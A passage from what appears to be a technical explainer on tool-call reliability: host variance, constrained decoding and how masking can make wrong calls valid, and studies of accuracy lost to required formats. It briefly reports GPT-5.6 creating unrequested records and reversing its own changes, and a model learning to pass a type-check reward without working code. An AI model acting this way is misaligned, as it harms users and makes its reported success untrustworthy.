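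Those remedies are good evidence of imitation because they changed the history but not the model or the tools. But the post is one user's account, with no count of failed sessions. It refers to issue 63875 in Claude Code's public tracker, which describes the same symptoms on Windows and was still open when edhiblemeer wrote the post. edhiblemeer recommends going back to Opus 4.7 or breaking the work into shorter tasks.

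Engineers have traced a similar effect in Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a blog post from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, examined sessions whose history contained identifiers from another system, such as `search:0`. The model then produced `search:2`, without the `functions.` prefix, and vLLM's parser discarded the call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting all old identifiers before passing the history to the model. Kimi K2 also sometimes called a tool that appeared in the history but was no longer available, such as an image generator.

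When a model copies its own earlier mistakes, one malformed call makes the next more likely, so errors cluster in a few sessions. A developer who tests only with short, fresh requests will underestimate how often they occur.

### The same model on different hosts

Anyone may run an open model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Their results differ more than identical weights would suggest. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 test requests to each host of Kimi K2 and measures what share of the resulting tool calls fit the schema. vLLM and SGLang, which appear in its results from November 2025, are programs for running models, and the other entries here are companies:

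| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

At Together, 355 of 1,266 calls to the 0905 version broke the schema. Failure rates depended on the model version as well as the host. DeepInfra had no failures with one version, but about an eighth of its calls failed with the other.

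Moonshot also checks whether a host's model calls tools at the right moments. It compares the host's responses with those of its own service and computes F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. Because sampling is random, two runs of the official service score only about 84% against each other, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80% for the 0905 version. Groq fell below that threshold at 69.5%, even though all of its calls fitted the schema. Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many calls as Moonshot's service.

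The vLLM post shows how such gaps arise. In its author's first run, the model made only 248 tool calls, of which 218 were valid, while Moonshot's service made 1,286, all valid. The author found three faults:

- As a security precaution, vLLM ignored a setting it did not recognise. The prompt therefore lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model carried on the conversation as plain text.
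- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template that builds the prompt pasted the list's code into the text.
- The parser expected a full stop in every identifier and threw away otherwise correct calls that had none.

After Moonshot's engineers changed the template, 318 of Kimi K2's 1,325 calls still failed validation. The post attributes these failures to calls to tools that were not available. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet apply to this model. So Kimi K2 may still try to write invalid calls despite its official score of 100%.

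That may explain why, in Moonshot's figures for the 0905 version, eight of the sixteen entries scored above 99.7% and six scored between 72% and 76%, with little in between. Most likely, only the high scorers enforced the schema. If so, roughly a quarter of this model's calls in the test were invalid without enforcement, and much of the difference between hosts reflects the model's own errors, which only some hosts block.

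OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, sees the same variation in real use. According to *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), it checks whether every tool call contains valid JSON, names a tool that exists and has arguments that match the schema. Hosts of the same model differed on these checks, and in how often they called tools at all, much more than ordinary benchmarks suggested. When OpenRouter began steering requests away from the worst hosts, error rates for GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, two open Chinese models, fell from about 8% to about 1%, and the rate for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 5.6% to 3.5% (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). These figures cover only a few days.

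Oliva found that quantization alone, which means storing a model's weights with less precision to save memory, had no measurable effect on tool calls, although customers often blame it. Oliva more often traced the failures to parsers. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many complaints about odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, and warns that users cannot tell a defect in the model from a mistake by the host. The distinction matters because a host can correct a template or a parser in an afternoon, but only further training can remove a model's tendency to call unavailable tools.

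### Error rates in the strongest models

Few public figures exist for the strongest models of late 2026. OpenRouter's *Tool Calling Accuracy* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 99.5% of tool-calling requests to Claude Opus 4.1 contained no invalid tool choice and no schema problem, and that GPT-5 did slightly better. Even at an error rate of 0.5% per request, an agent that makes 100 requests would have at least one such error about 39% of the time, if the errors were independent.

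Tabbit's *OpenRouter* (2026), a summary on a browser company's website, lists newer structured-output error rates for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The rate was 8.3% through Anthropic's own service, 33.1% through Amazon Bedrock and 38.5% through Microsoft Azure. The summary does not define an error, and each host serves different customers with different schemas. Oliva warns that such traffic does not permit clean comparisons, so these numbers cannot be used as an error rate for the model.

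*GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, by the AI evaluation company Toloka, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same 711 office tasks, each run five times. The rate of tool errors of all kinds fell from 21% with GPT-5.5 to between 7% and 10% with GPT-5.6. Nearly all of the improvement came from airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 often violated a customer-service system's schemas and GPT-5.6 followed them. In the other five areas, error rates stayed level or rose by up to 5.7 percentage points. An average across tools can therefore hide one schema that a model handles badly. Although GPT-5.6 made better-formed calls, its rate of correctly completed tasks was 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points lower, depending on the version and settings. It more often repeated an action, reversed its own changes or created records that nobody had asked for.

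## How constrained decoding enforces a format

Constrained decoding changes only the last step of generation, when the sampler picks a token, and not the model itself. Before each pick, a program called a grammar engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and blocks the rest. Moonshot's service uses this method to stop Kimi K2 from calling tools that are not available. The engine checks only the form of an output, but blocking tokens also influences which well-formed output the model writes.

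### The masking step

The procedure has six steps:

1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema into rules that it can apply to a partly written output.
2. During generation, it keeps track of its state, which is the position in those rules that the text has reached.
3. Before each new token, it finds the tokens after which the output could still become valid.
4. It masks every other token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
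5. It renormalises the rest, which means scaling their probabilities up until they add to one.
6. The sampler draws a token, the engine updates its state, and the process returns to step 3.

If p(i) is the model's probability for token i, and a(i) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one, the sampler draws from

q(i) = p(i) · a(i) / Σ_j p(j) · a(j)

Suppose the cleanup agent has written the path and the field name `"recursive"`, and the schema requires true or false next. The model gives `true` a probability of 0.55, `false` 0.15, the digit `1` 0.05, and a quotation mark, which would begin a string such as "yes", 0.25. The engine blocks the digit and the quotation mark. The probabilities of the two allowed tokens add up to 0.70, so `true` rises to 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79 and `false` to about 0.21. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan et al., 2024) points out that the ratio between them stays the same.

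The engine also blocks the token that ends the output until the last bracket has closed, so the model cannot stop halfway through an object.

### Why nested JSON needs a stack

The form of the rules depends on how much the engine has to keep in memory. A regular expression is a pattern for text, such as "some digits, perhaps a full stop, then more digits". The engine can check text against it with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads characters.

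*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) applies this number pattern to a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the engine blocks only `A`. If the model writes `1`, the same four tokens remain available. If it writes `.2`, a second full stop would break the pattern, so only `42` and `1` remain. The automaton needs only a few states because it tracks little more than whether a full stop has appeared.

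JSON can require much more memory because objects and lists can be nested inside one another, and every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A machine with a fixed number of states can track nesting only up to some fixed depth, but JSON has no maximum depth. A pushdown automaton can track any depth because it has a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. It adds an entry to the stack when a bracket opens and removes the top entry when the matching bracket closes.

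The rules for formats with unlimited nesting form a context-free grammar, in which a rule may refer to itself. For example, a JSON value can be a list, and a list contains values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, includes a recursive schema for web pages, in which each element has a list of children that are also elements. The deletion tool's two fields have no such nesting, so a finite automaton is enough.

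### Tokens that cross boundaries

Grammars describe sequences of characters, but models generate tokens, whose boundaries do not match the grammar's. Willard and Louf give the example of the Python line `def foo(): pass`, split into the tokens `d`, `ef`, `f`, `oo(`, `):`, a space and `pass`. After the third token, an ordinary parser would read `f` as the function's full name. The next token completes the name and opens the argument list. An engine therefore has to check each candidate token against the grammar character by character, sometimes across several rules. Some tokens contain only part of a character, so Dong and colleagues' engine works with bytes, the smaller units in which computers store characters.

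The same text can also correspond to several token sequences. A model might write `"recursive"` as one token or as three, and its later predictions depend on which tokens came before as well as on the text they spell. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes how this affects a method for speeding up decoding. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as a field name, the engine inserts the required text without waiting for the model to produce it. The engine may split that text into different tokens than the model would have chosen, which can change the values the model writes afterwards, including a tool call's arguments. This can happen even when the sampler always takes the top-scoring token.

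### Making it fast

A simple engine would test every token in the vocabulary at each generation step, and Meta's Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Willard and Louf's open-source library, Outlines, avoids this by indexing, before generation starts, the tokens that the automaton would accept from each state. During generation, the engine only has to look up the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

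An index of this kind cannot cover every case once a stack is involved, because a stack has infinitely many possible contents. But most tokens can be checked without looking at the whole stack, and Dong and colleagues' engine, XGrammar, relies on this. Inside a string, for instance, a token of ordinary letters is valid however deeply the string is nested. A token that closes the string and then a bracket is valid only if the right kind of bracket is open, so the engine has to check the stack. For JSON and Llama 3.1, only 1,134 tokens needed this check, and further analysis of the grammar cut the number to 120. XGrammar stores the answers for all the other tokens beforehand and does the remaining checks while the graphics processor computes the model's next scores. It took as little as a hundredth of the time per token that earlier engines needed.

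*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that, for any given token, a finite automaton can recognise all the parser stacks that accept it. An engine can therefore classify the current stack and look up a stored mask of allowed tokens. With this method, models wrote Java, Go, Python and JSON almost as fast as without constraints, so speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the constraints off.

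Agents mix ordinary prose with tool calls, and each tool has its own schema, which complicates constrained decoding. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) handles this with tags. The model writes freely until it produces a marker such as `<function=get_weather>`, and the engine then applies that tool's schema until the call is complete. Because an agent may have hundreds of tools, the engine prepares many masks only when it needs them and reuses the parts that different schemas share. This made preparation more than six times faster than in earlier engines.

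In such a system, the constraint does nothing until the marker appears. It cannot help if the model never starts a call, as often happened with the small models that Huang and colleagues examined. If the model writes a stray word instead of the marker, as in edhiblemeer's sessions, the engine treats the whole call as prose.

### How masking can favour a wrong answer

Masking makes every completed output valid, but it can change how often each valid output appears. For example, a model might choose A as its first token with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. It then writes a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The only correct answer is B followed by a valid ending.

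With free sampling, the model produces A, the wrong answer, with a valid ending in 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of runs. It produces the correct answer with a valid ending in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of runs, and the remaining 90.1% are invalid.

Masking does not affect the first token, because A and B can both lead to a valid output. The model still starts with A 90% of the time. It would then have written an invalid ending 99% of the time, but the engine blocks every invalid ending. The resulting output has a valid format and a wrong answer.

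A third method, conditioning on validity, uses the model's own probabilities for complete outputs but counts only the valid ones. Valid outputs make up 0.9% + 9% = 9.9% of the total, so the correct answer's share is 9 / 9.9, or about 91%.

| Method | Wrong but valid | Correct | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | 0.9% | 9% | 90.1% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Conditioning on validity | 9% | 91% | 0% |

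These numbers are chosen to show the effect at its strongest. A model that has learned a format well rarely starts an output it cannot finish correctly, so the three methods then give nearly the same results.

The example shows first that masking differs from conditioning. Conditioning returns what the model would have written, given that it had to use the format. A constrained decoder uses masking, which checks whether a valid ending exists but not how likely the model is to write one.

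Masking can also turn detectable errors into undetected ones. Under free sampling, a validator would reject 90.1% of the outputs, and less than 1% would pass but be wrong. Under masking, every output passes the validator and 90% are wrong. Without masking, a harness that allows three independent attempts would get a valid output 27% of the time (1 − 0.901³) and the correct answer about 24% of the time. In most of the other cases, it would stop with an error. With masking, it would get the correct answer 10% of the time and otherwise act on a wrong one.

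Still, masking raised the chance that a single attempt would be correct from 9% to 10%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that this chance can never fall if the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. At each step, masking divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. That total is at most one, so the division cannot lower the token's probability. In the example, valid endings after B have a total probability of 0.9, so the correct answer's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.10.

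The danger remains because the proof covers only how often the model is right, not the consequences of its errors. A benchmark that scores invalid and wrong answers equally would show a small improvement here. But when an agent deletes folders, a wrong call may destroy the files, whereas an invalid one only has to be retried.

In their paper, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it generated the answer that he was born "in about 1895 in Mille Medad, near Paris". With a pattern that allowed only a year from 1900 to 1999, it produced 1952. Both answers are wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928, but only the first would have failed a check that the answer is just a four-digit year.

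The same thing could happen inside a single word. Suppose the cleanup tool's action field accepts only "delete" or "archive", but the model gives most of its probability to "defer". If the vocabulary splits both "defer" and "delete" after `de`, the engine allows `de` because it begins "delete". It then blocks `fer`, which leaves "delete" as the only valid completion, and the agent orders a deletion. Without masking, the model would have written "defer", and a validator would have rejected the call.

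### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to sample from the conditional distribution. Their method gives each token an additional weight c(i), the probability that the model, writing freely after token i, would finish with a valid output:

r(i) = p(i) · c(i) / Σ_j p(j) · c(j)

In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. The products are 0.009 and 0.09, so B is correctly ten times as likely as A. Masking is equivalent to setting c to 1 for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking gives the conditional distribution at a given step only if c is the same for all allowed tokens.

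Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with Mixtral, an open model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, that share fell to 30%. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masking and conditioning on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. They used the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Qwen3-8B, an open model, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, but the unconstrained model would have written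 a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The gap can be measured exactly for such small sets of valid strings, but these results are weak evidence of its size for a typical tool call.

The difficulty is that the weight c depends on every possible continuation. Nie and colleagues prove that computing it exactly for context-free grammars in general is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems where even finding one can be hard. Practical methods therefore trade accuracy for time:

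- **Rejection sampling** generates freely and discards invalid outputs. It is exact, but in the A/B example it needs about ten attempts for each valid output.
- **ASAp**, Park and colleagues' method, begins as ordinary masking and learns from each sample how much probability led to invalid text. After it has drawn 00000 once, it knows that almost nothing valid follows an initial 0 and chooses 0 less often. It approaches the exact distribution only over many samples.
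- **Sequential Monte Carlo**, as Princis et al. (2025), in *TreeCoder*, describe it, develops a group of partial outputs in parallel and periodically resamples them.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo** starts with a complete output and repeatedly rewrites it from some point onwards. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) applies this to test inputs for finding bugs in software, and reports that inputs from plain masking reached fewer parts of the tested programs.
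- **Approximately aligned decoding** goes back only part of the way after an error and keeps most of the text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) acknowledges that this still makes some outputs too likely, and presents it as a compromise between cost and accuracy.

These methods need extra samples for each request, which most commercial services would find too slow. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIM, a system that does the extra work in advance. It uses 1,000 free outputs per grammar to train a small model that estimates c from the engine's current state and the candidate token. On grammars for database queries and for formulas about binary numbers, SHIM's results were on average four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking's, measured by KL divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas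 ASAp took up to 20 times as long. Özgü and colleagues did not test tool calls, but the approach looks practical for an agent that repeatedly uses the same few tools.

Conditioning also has limits, because it reproduces the model's preferences among valid outputs, which may be poor, and hides cases where the model would otherwise have produced invalid output. A model that starts with A and then almost always breaks the format may have been about to output something that the schema can't represent. A harness that retries can at least count the failures. A masking engine could provide a similar warning by reporting how much probability it blocked, which in the example is 99% after A.

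### When the rules leave out valid answers

Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues studied what happens when it may not. They distinguish three sets of programs, which they call languages. The model's language contains the programs it is likely to write, the target language contains the valid programs, and the permitted language contains the programs the decoder allows. They argue that constraints help only when the three match. They call this match "alignment", a different sense from the alignment of an AI system with human values.

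The first decoder tested enforces the syntax and data types of TypeScript, a programming language. It doesn't support the whole language and rejects, for example, calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. Six open models solved more problems without constraints in almost every setting, and never significantly fewer. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. The decoder's checker also rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that a smaller model had written without constraints and that compiled without errors.

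One of those programs called a function, `isPalindrome`, before defining it. Under constraints, the decoder accepted the first two letters, because TypeScript has built-in functions that start with "is", and then blocked the rest. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that are not numbers. The program gave wrong answers, but neither the compiler nor the decoder reported an error. This is the "defer" problem in a real system. In other runs the model repeated itself until it ran out of time, which a developer would at least notice.

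Biagiola and colleagues then tested a complete grammar for TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Using the grammar raised exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B. It made no difference to the larger Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, which scored 62.5% either way. This largest model had learned to write a space before the equals sign, although the space has no meaning in TOML. When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid that space, the model's score fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time.

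The results suggest that a gap in the rules matters when a model relies on what is missing, which is a slightly weaker claim than "only when the three match". Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested names did no harm, and the same ban on spaces barely affected Qwen-2.5-32B. Developers cannot tell which gaps will matter without testing each model.

Training the models to satisfy the TypeScript decoder helped only partly. With constrained decoding, Qwen-2.5-32B improved from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below unconstrained generation. The smaller model's unconstrained answers got slightly worse, which Biagiola and colleagues attribute to a reward for passing the type check whether or not the program worked.

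Tool schemas are much simpler than programming languages, so a complete set of rules is easier to write. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, generated constraints automatically from the published specifications of web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments, and the share of correct requests roughly tripled on average when models had to write the whole request. But a schema can describe a tool completely and still leave out what the situation requires. The deletion tool's schema fully describes its two fields but has no field for the trial run that the model tried to request.

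### Models that write many tokens at once

Masking relies on the model writing from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with every position blank and fills in several at once over multiple rounds. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) explains why a separate mask for each position fails. If the output must be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both acceptable, so both masks must allow a full stop. A model that picks the two characters independently may then write "..", which is not a number.

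Their solution uses this independence. In each round, a diffusion model predicts every blank separately, so the probability of a complete output is the product of the individual predictions. The algorithm can therefore work backwards through a finite automaton and add up the probabilities of all valid endings, which is usually infeasible for left-to-right models. It then samples exactly from that round's distribution over valid outputs. The distribution over the whole generation is still an approximation, because the model makes new predictions in each round. The method also works only for constraints that a finite automaton can express, which excludes JSON with unlimited nesting.

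On a set of function-calling tasks, constrained decoding raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took its most likely choice. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. Constrained decoding added less than 5% to the time taken. Random sampling harms this model much more because it chooses tokens separately, and those tokens can easily fail to fit together.

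### What strict mode guarantees

Providers market constrained decoding as a guarantee. OpenAI's guide states that with Structured Outputs a response will always follow the developer's schema, so it cannot omit a required field or contain a value outside a fixed list. An older setting, JSON mode, guarantees only valid JSON. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a GPT-4o model matched the schema in 100% of the company's own tests. For tool calls, developers enable the guarantee by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a similar guarantee for the names and types of tool arguments.

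The guarantee covers only completed outputs. OpenAI's guide warns that a response may not match the schema if it reaches the length limit. The engine can prevent the model from ending an object early, but the service can still cut the output off. The limit might fall in the middle of a path and leave `{"path": "C:\\work\\old`. A strict parser rejects this fragment, so the error is visible unless other code tries to repair the fragment. This can happen with any provider that limits output length.

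A refusal is the other exception in OpenAI's guide. If the model declines a request for safety reasons, its answer does not have to fit the schema, and OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field that a program can detect. A required format may also affect whether a model refuses.

Strict mode does not check whether values are correct, so the wrong-folder call would pass. The guide says developers have no need to "validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". That is reasonable advice about formatting, but a developer who takes it to mean that no validation is needed may remove the code that checks whether a path is inside an approved folder.

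According to the guide, OpenAI supports much of JSON Schema but leaves out some features for performance or technical reasons. The first request with a new schema takes longer because the service has to process the schema. Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs* that when the feature launched in 2024, every object had to forbid extra fields and list all its fields as required. If such a schema doesn't allow a value like "unknown", strict mode forces a model that lacks the information to make something up.

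A context-free grammar cannot enforce every rule. For example, it cannot check that a freely chosen name has not appeared before, because that would require a record of all earlier names. In Biagiola and colleagues' TOML tests, Qwen-2.5-32B made 102 errors in 1,000 files without constraints, and 66 of them were conflicting names. With the complete grammar, 6.6% of its files were still invalid, which suggests that the grammar removed the other errors and left the conflicting names.

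The guarantee also depends on the engine's code being correct. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other engines often crashed or gave incorrect outputs. The paper presents a competing tool, and its findings may be out of date, but checking the output again with an ordinary validator takes almost no effort.

Finally, the schema has to match the program that receives the output. OpenAI's guide reminds developers to keep the schema consistent with the data types in their code. Otherwise, an output can satisfy the schema and still crash the program, as CrowdStrike's pattern file did.

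## Does format enforcement make models reason worse?

A model that has to answer in JSON sometimes does worse at a task than the same model answering in prose. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss as

format tax = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

Suppose a user asks the cleanup agent to delete every build that no customer still runs. The agent has to compare version numbers with a customer list before it can name a folder. If the format leaves no room for that comparison, the agent may write a valid call with the wrong path. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much structured output worsens reasoning, and whether the harm comes from asking for a format or from enforcing one.

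### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of getting a structured answer from a model. The strictest was JSON mode. In the second, the prompt described the format but nothing enforced it. In the third, the model answered in ordinary language and a further step converted the answer. Tam and colleagues reported a "significant decline" in reasoning under format restrictions. The third method did about as well as free text for most models, although the conversion slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's scores. JSON mode sometimes helped. It markedly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions, and Tam and colleagues suspect this was because a limited choice of answers left less room for error.

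Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of dottxt, a company that sells structured generation. The reply focuses on the task with the worst result, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. For example, "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. The original chart showed Llama 3 8B scoring about 70% in prose and below 10% in JSON mode. Kurt found that the JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or showing a schema.

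The scoring was also unreliable. Tam and colleagues had used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from the prose. On one set of recorded outputs, Kurt found the correct answer in 35% of cases with a strict text pattern, 57% with Haiku and 61% with a more tolerant set of patterns.

With a better prompt, which showed the schema and a worked example, the same model scored 73% on the task without enforcement and 77% with it. The test has only 150 questions, so the gain is six answers. On two other tasks, structured output scored one and three points higher. These results are good evidence against the collapse in the original chart, but they don't prove that enforcement helps. A later review, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), calls the reply compelling but still reaches the conclusion in its title.

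The two sides partly measured different things. Tam and colleagues compared JSON with prose. Kurt's 73% and 77% both come from JSON output with the same prompt, so the difference between them shows only the effect of masking.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

The tax therefore has two parts:

format tax = (free − requested) + (requested − enforced)

The first bracket is how much asking for the format in the prompt worsens reasoning, and the second is how much masking tokens during generation worsens it.

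Lee and colleagues measured both on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones. The models solved competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, first in free text and then in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without masking. The formats were simple; the JSON schema for mathematics, for example, had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. When an output failed to parse, the researchers still searched it for the answer, so a missing bracket did not by itself count as a mistake.

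For the open models, this gave 144 combinations of model, task, format and masking. Accuracy was significantly lower than in free text in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. The drop was largest in mathematics. Averaged over several prompts, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84.0% in free text to 74.9% when asked for JSON, and to 68.4% when masking was added.

Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while masking lowered it by another 1.6. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy in free text was 61.5%. If this pattern is general, better decoders such as the grammar-aligned methods can recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

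Three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost little or nothing when asked to follow a format, and often did better. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average. Some of the gains came from requiring models to write out their reasoning. In free text, one open model answered 16% of the logic puzzles with a bare guess, and a format with a required reasoning field prevented this.

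Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite split on 200 grade-school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K, each run five times:

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of request | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of masking | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

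A negative value means the model scored higher. Two of the three models did better when asked for JSON, and Llama lost a quarter of the available marks only when the decoder enforced JSON. Verma calls such models "grammar-fragile", but the term doesn't explain why this happens.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because an average loss of 1.6 points can hide a few very large losses. Lee and colleagues report one such case. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on mathematics in free text and nearly the same when asked for XML, but only 29.5% when a grammar enforced the XML format. With the grammar, it began writing placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that the skill did not carry over to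 other formats. Masking therefore seems to lower scores slightly for most models and severely for a few, and a developer can find out how much it affects a particular model only by testing that model with the intended grammar.

The effect of asking for JSON also depends on the task. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, and the request lowered its score by 9.1 points on competition problems but raised it by 4.2 on grade-school ones.

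### Long schemas and short token limits

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty directly on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The ordinary prompt was 82 characters long. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required fields for the known values, the approach, a verified step-by-step solution and the final answer. Because a longer prompt might hurt performance on its own, Fan added a control that asked for the same analysis in 1,280 characters of instructions but let the model answer in prose. Nothing enforced the schema, so masking caused none of the losses here.

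| Model | Short prompt, prose | Long prompt, prose | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. On the hard problems, Haiku's score fell by 36 points, and the long instructions account for only 8 of those.

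Lee and colleagues had found that the same Haiku gained three points on mathematics with enforced JSON. Output length explains most of this contradiction. Fan's runs stopped after 2,048 tokens, and with the long schema Haiku hit that limit in 49% of its answers, nearly all of which were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens it scored 84.0%, less than five points below free text. Shortening the schema worked just as well. With a single reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score in the same batch. Problem difficulty explains little of the contradiction, because Haiku's free-text scores in the two studies were similar (91.8% and 88.7%). So the two papers agree about Haiku when the schema is short, and a long schema greatly reduces accuracy mainly when the answer exceeds the token limit.

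Verma nearly published a false tax of this kind. In a first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text because its reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer. The score was so far below the model's usual 92% that Verma looked for a fault and found one, but a smaller error would have been easy to miss.

Token limits do not explain every loss. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and still lost 28 points, and a limit four times as high raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names competes with the mathematics for a model's limited capacity. This fits the weaker models' results, but Fan could not observe any such competition without access to the models' internals. Capacity is also hard to measure independently, since Sonnet and Haiku scored nearly the same in free text but reacted very differently to the schema.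 Fan points out that Sonnet solved the same problems in a median of 94 tokens and Haiku in 665, which leaves Sonnet many more tokens for the extra fields.

Sonnet's immunity is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test from another batch, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to an unannounced change in Anthropic's service. Even if that is right, only the long-schema results fell, so anyone using a long schema would still get worse answers because of the format.

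Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, and its score on graduate science questions fell four points. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, and Fan decided to pool them only after seeing the results. With extended thinking, in which a model reasons before writing its visible answer, Opus reached 94.7% in JSON. At most, this is a hint that answering in JSON slightly lowers strong models' accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability.

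Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, give a reason to be careful with such hints. They varied instructions and formats on eight reasoning tasks and used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions. Simple score comparisons suggested gains in some cases and losses in others, but the causal analysis found that format had no effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the instructions also played a part. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. However, in Fan's tests GPT-4o lost 12 points on hard mathematics with the long schema, so finding little effect on one set of tasks does not rule out a loss on harder ones.

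### Forced tool calls

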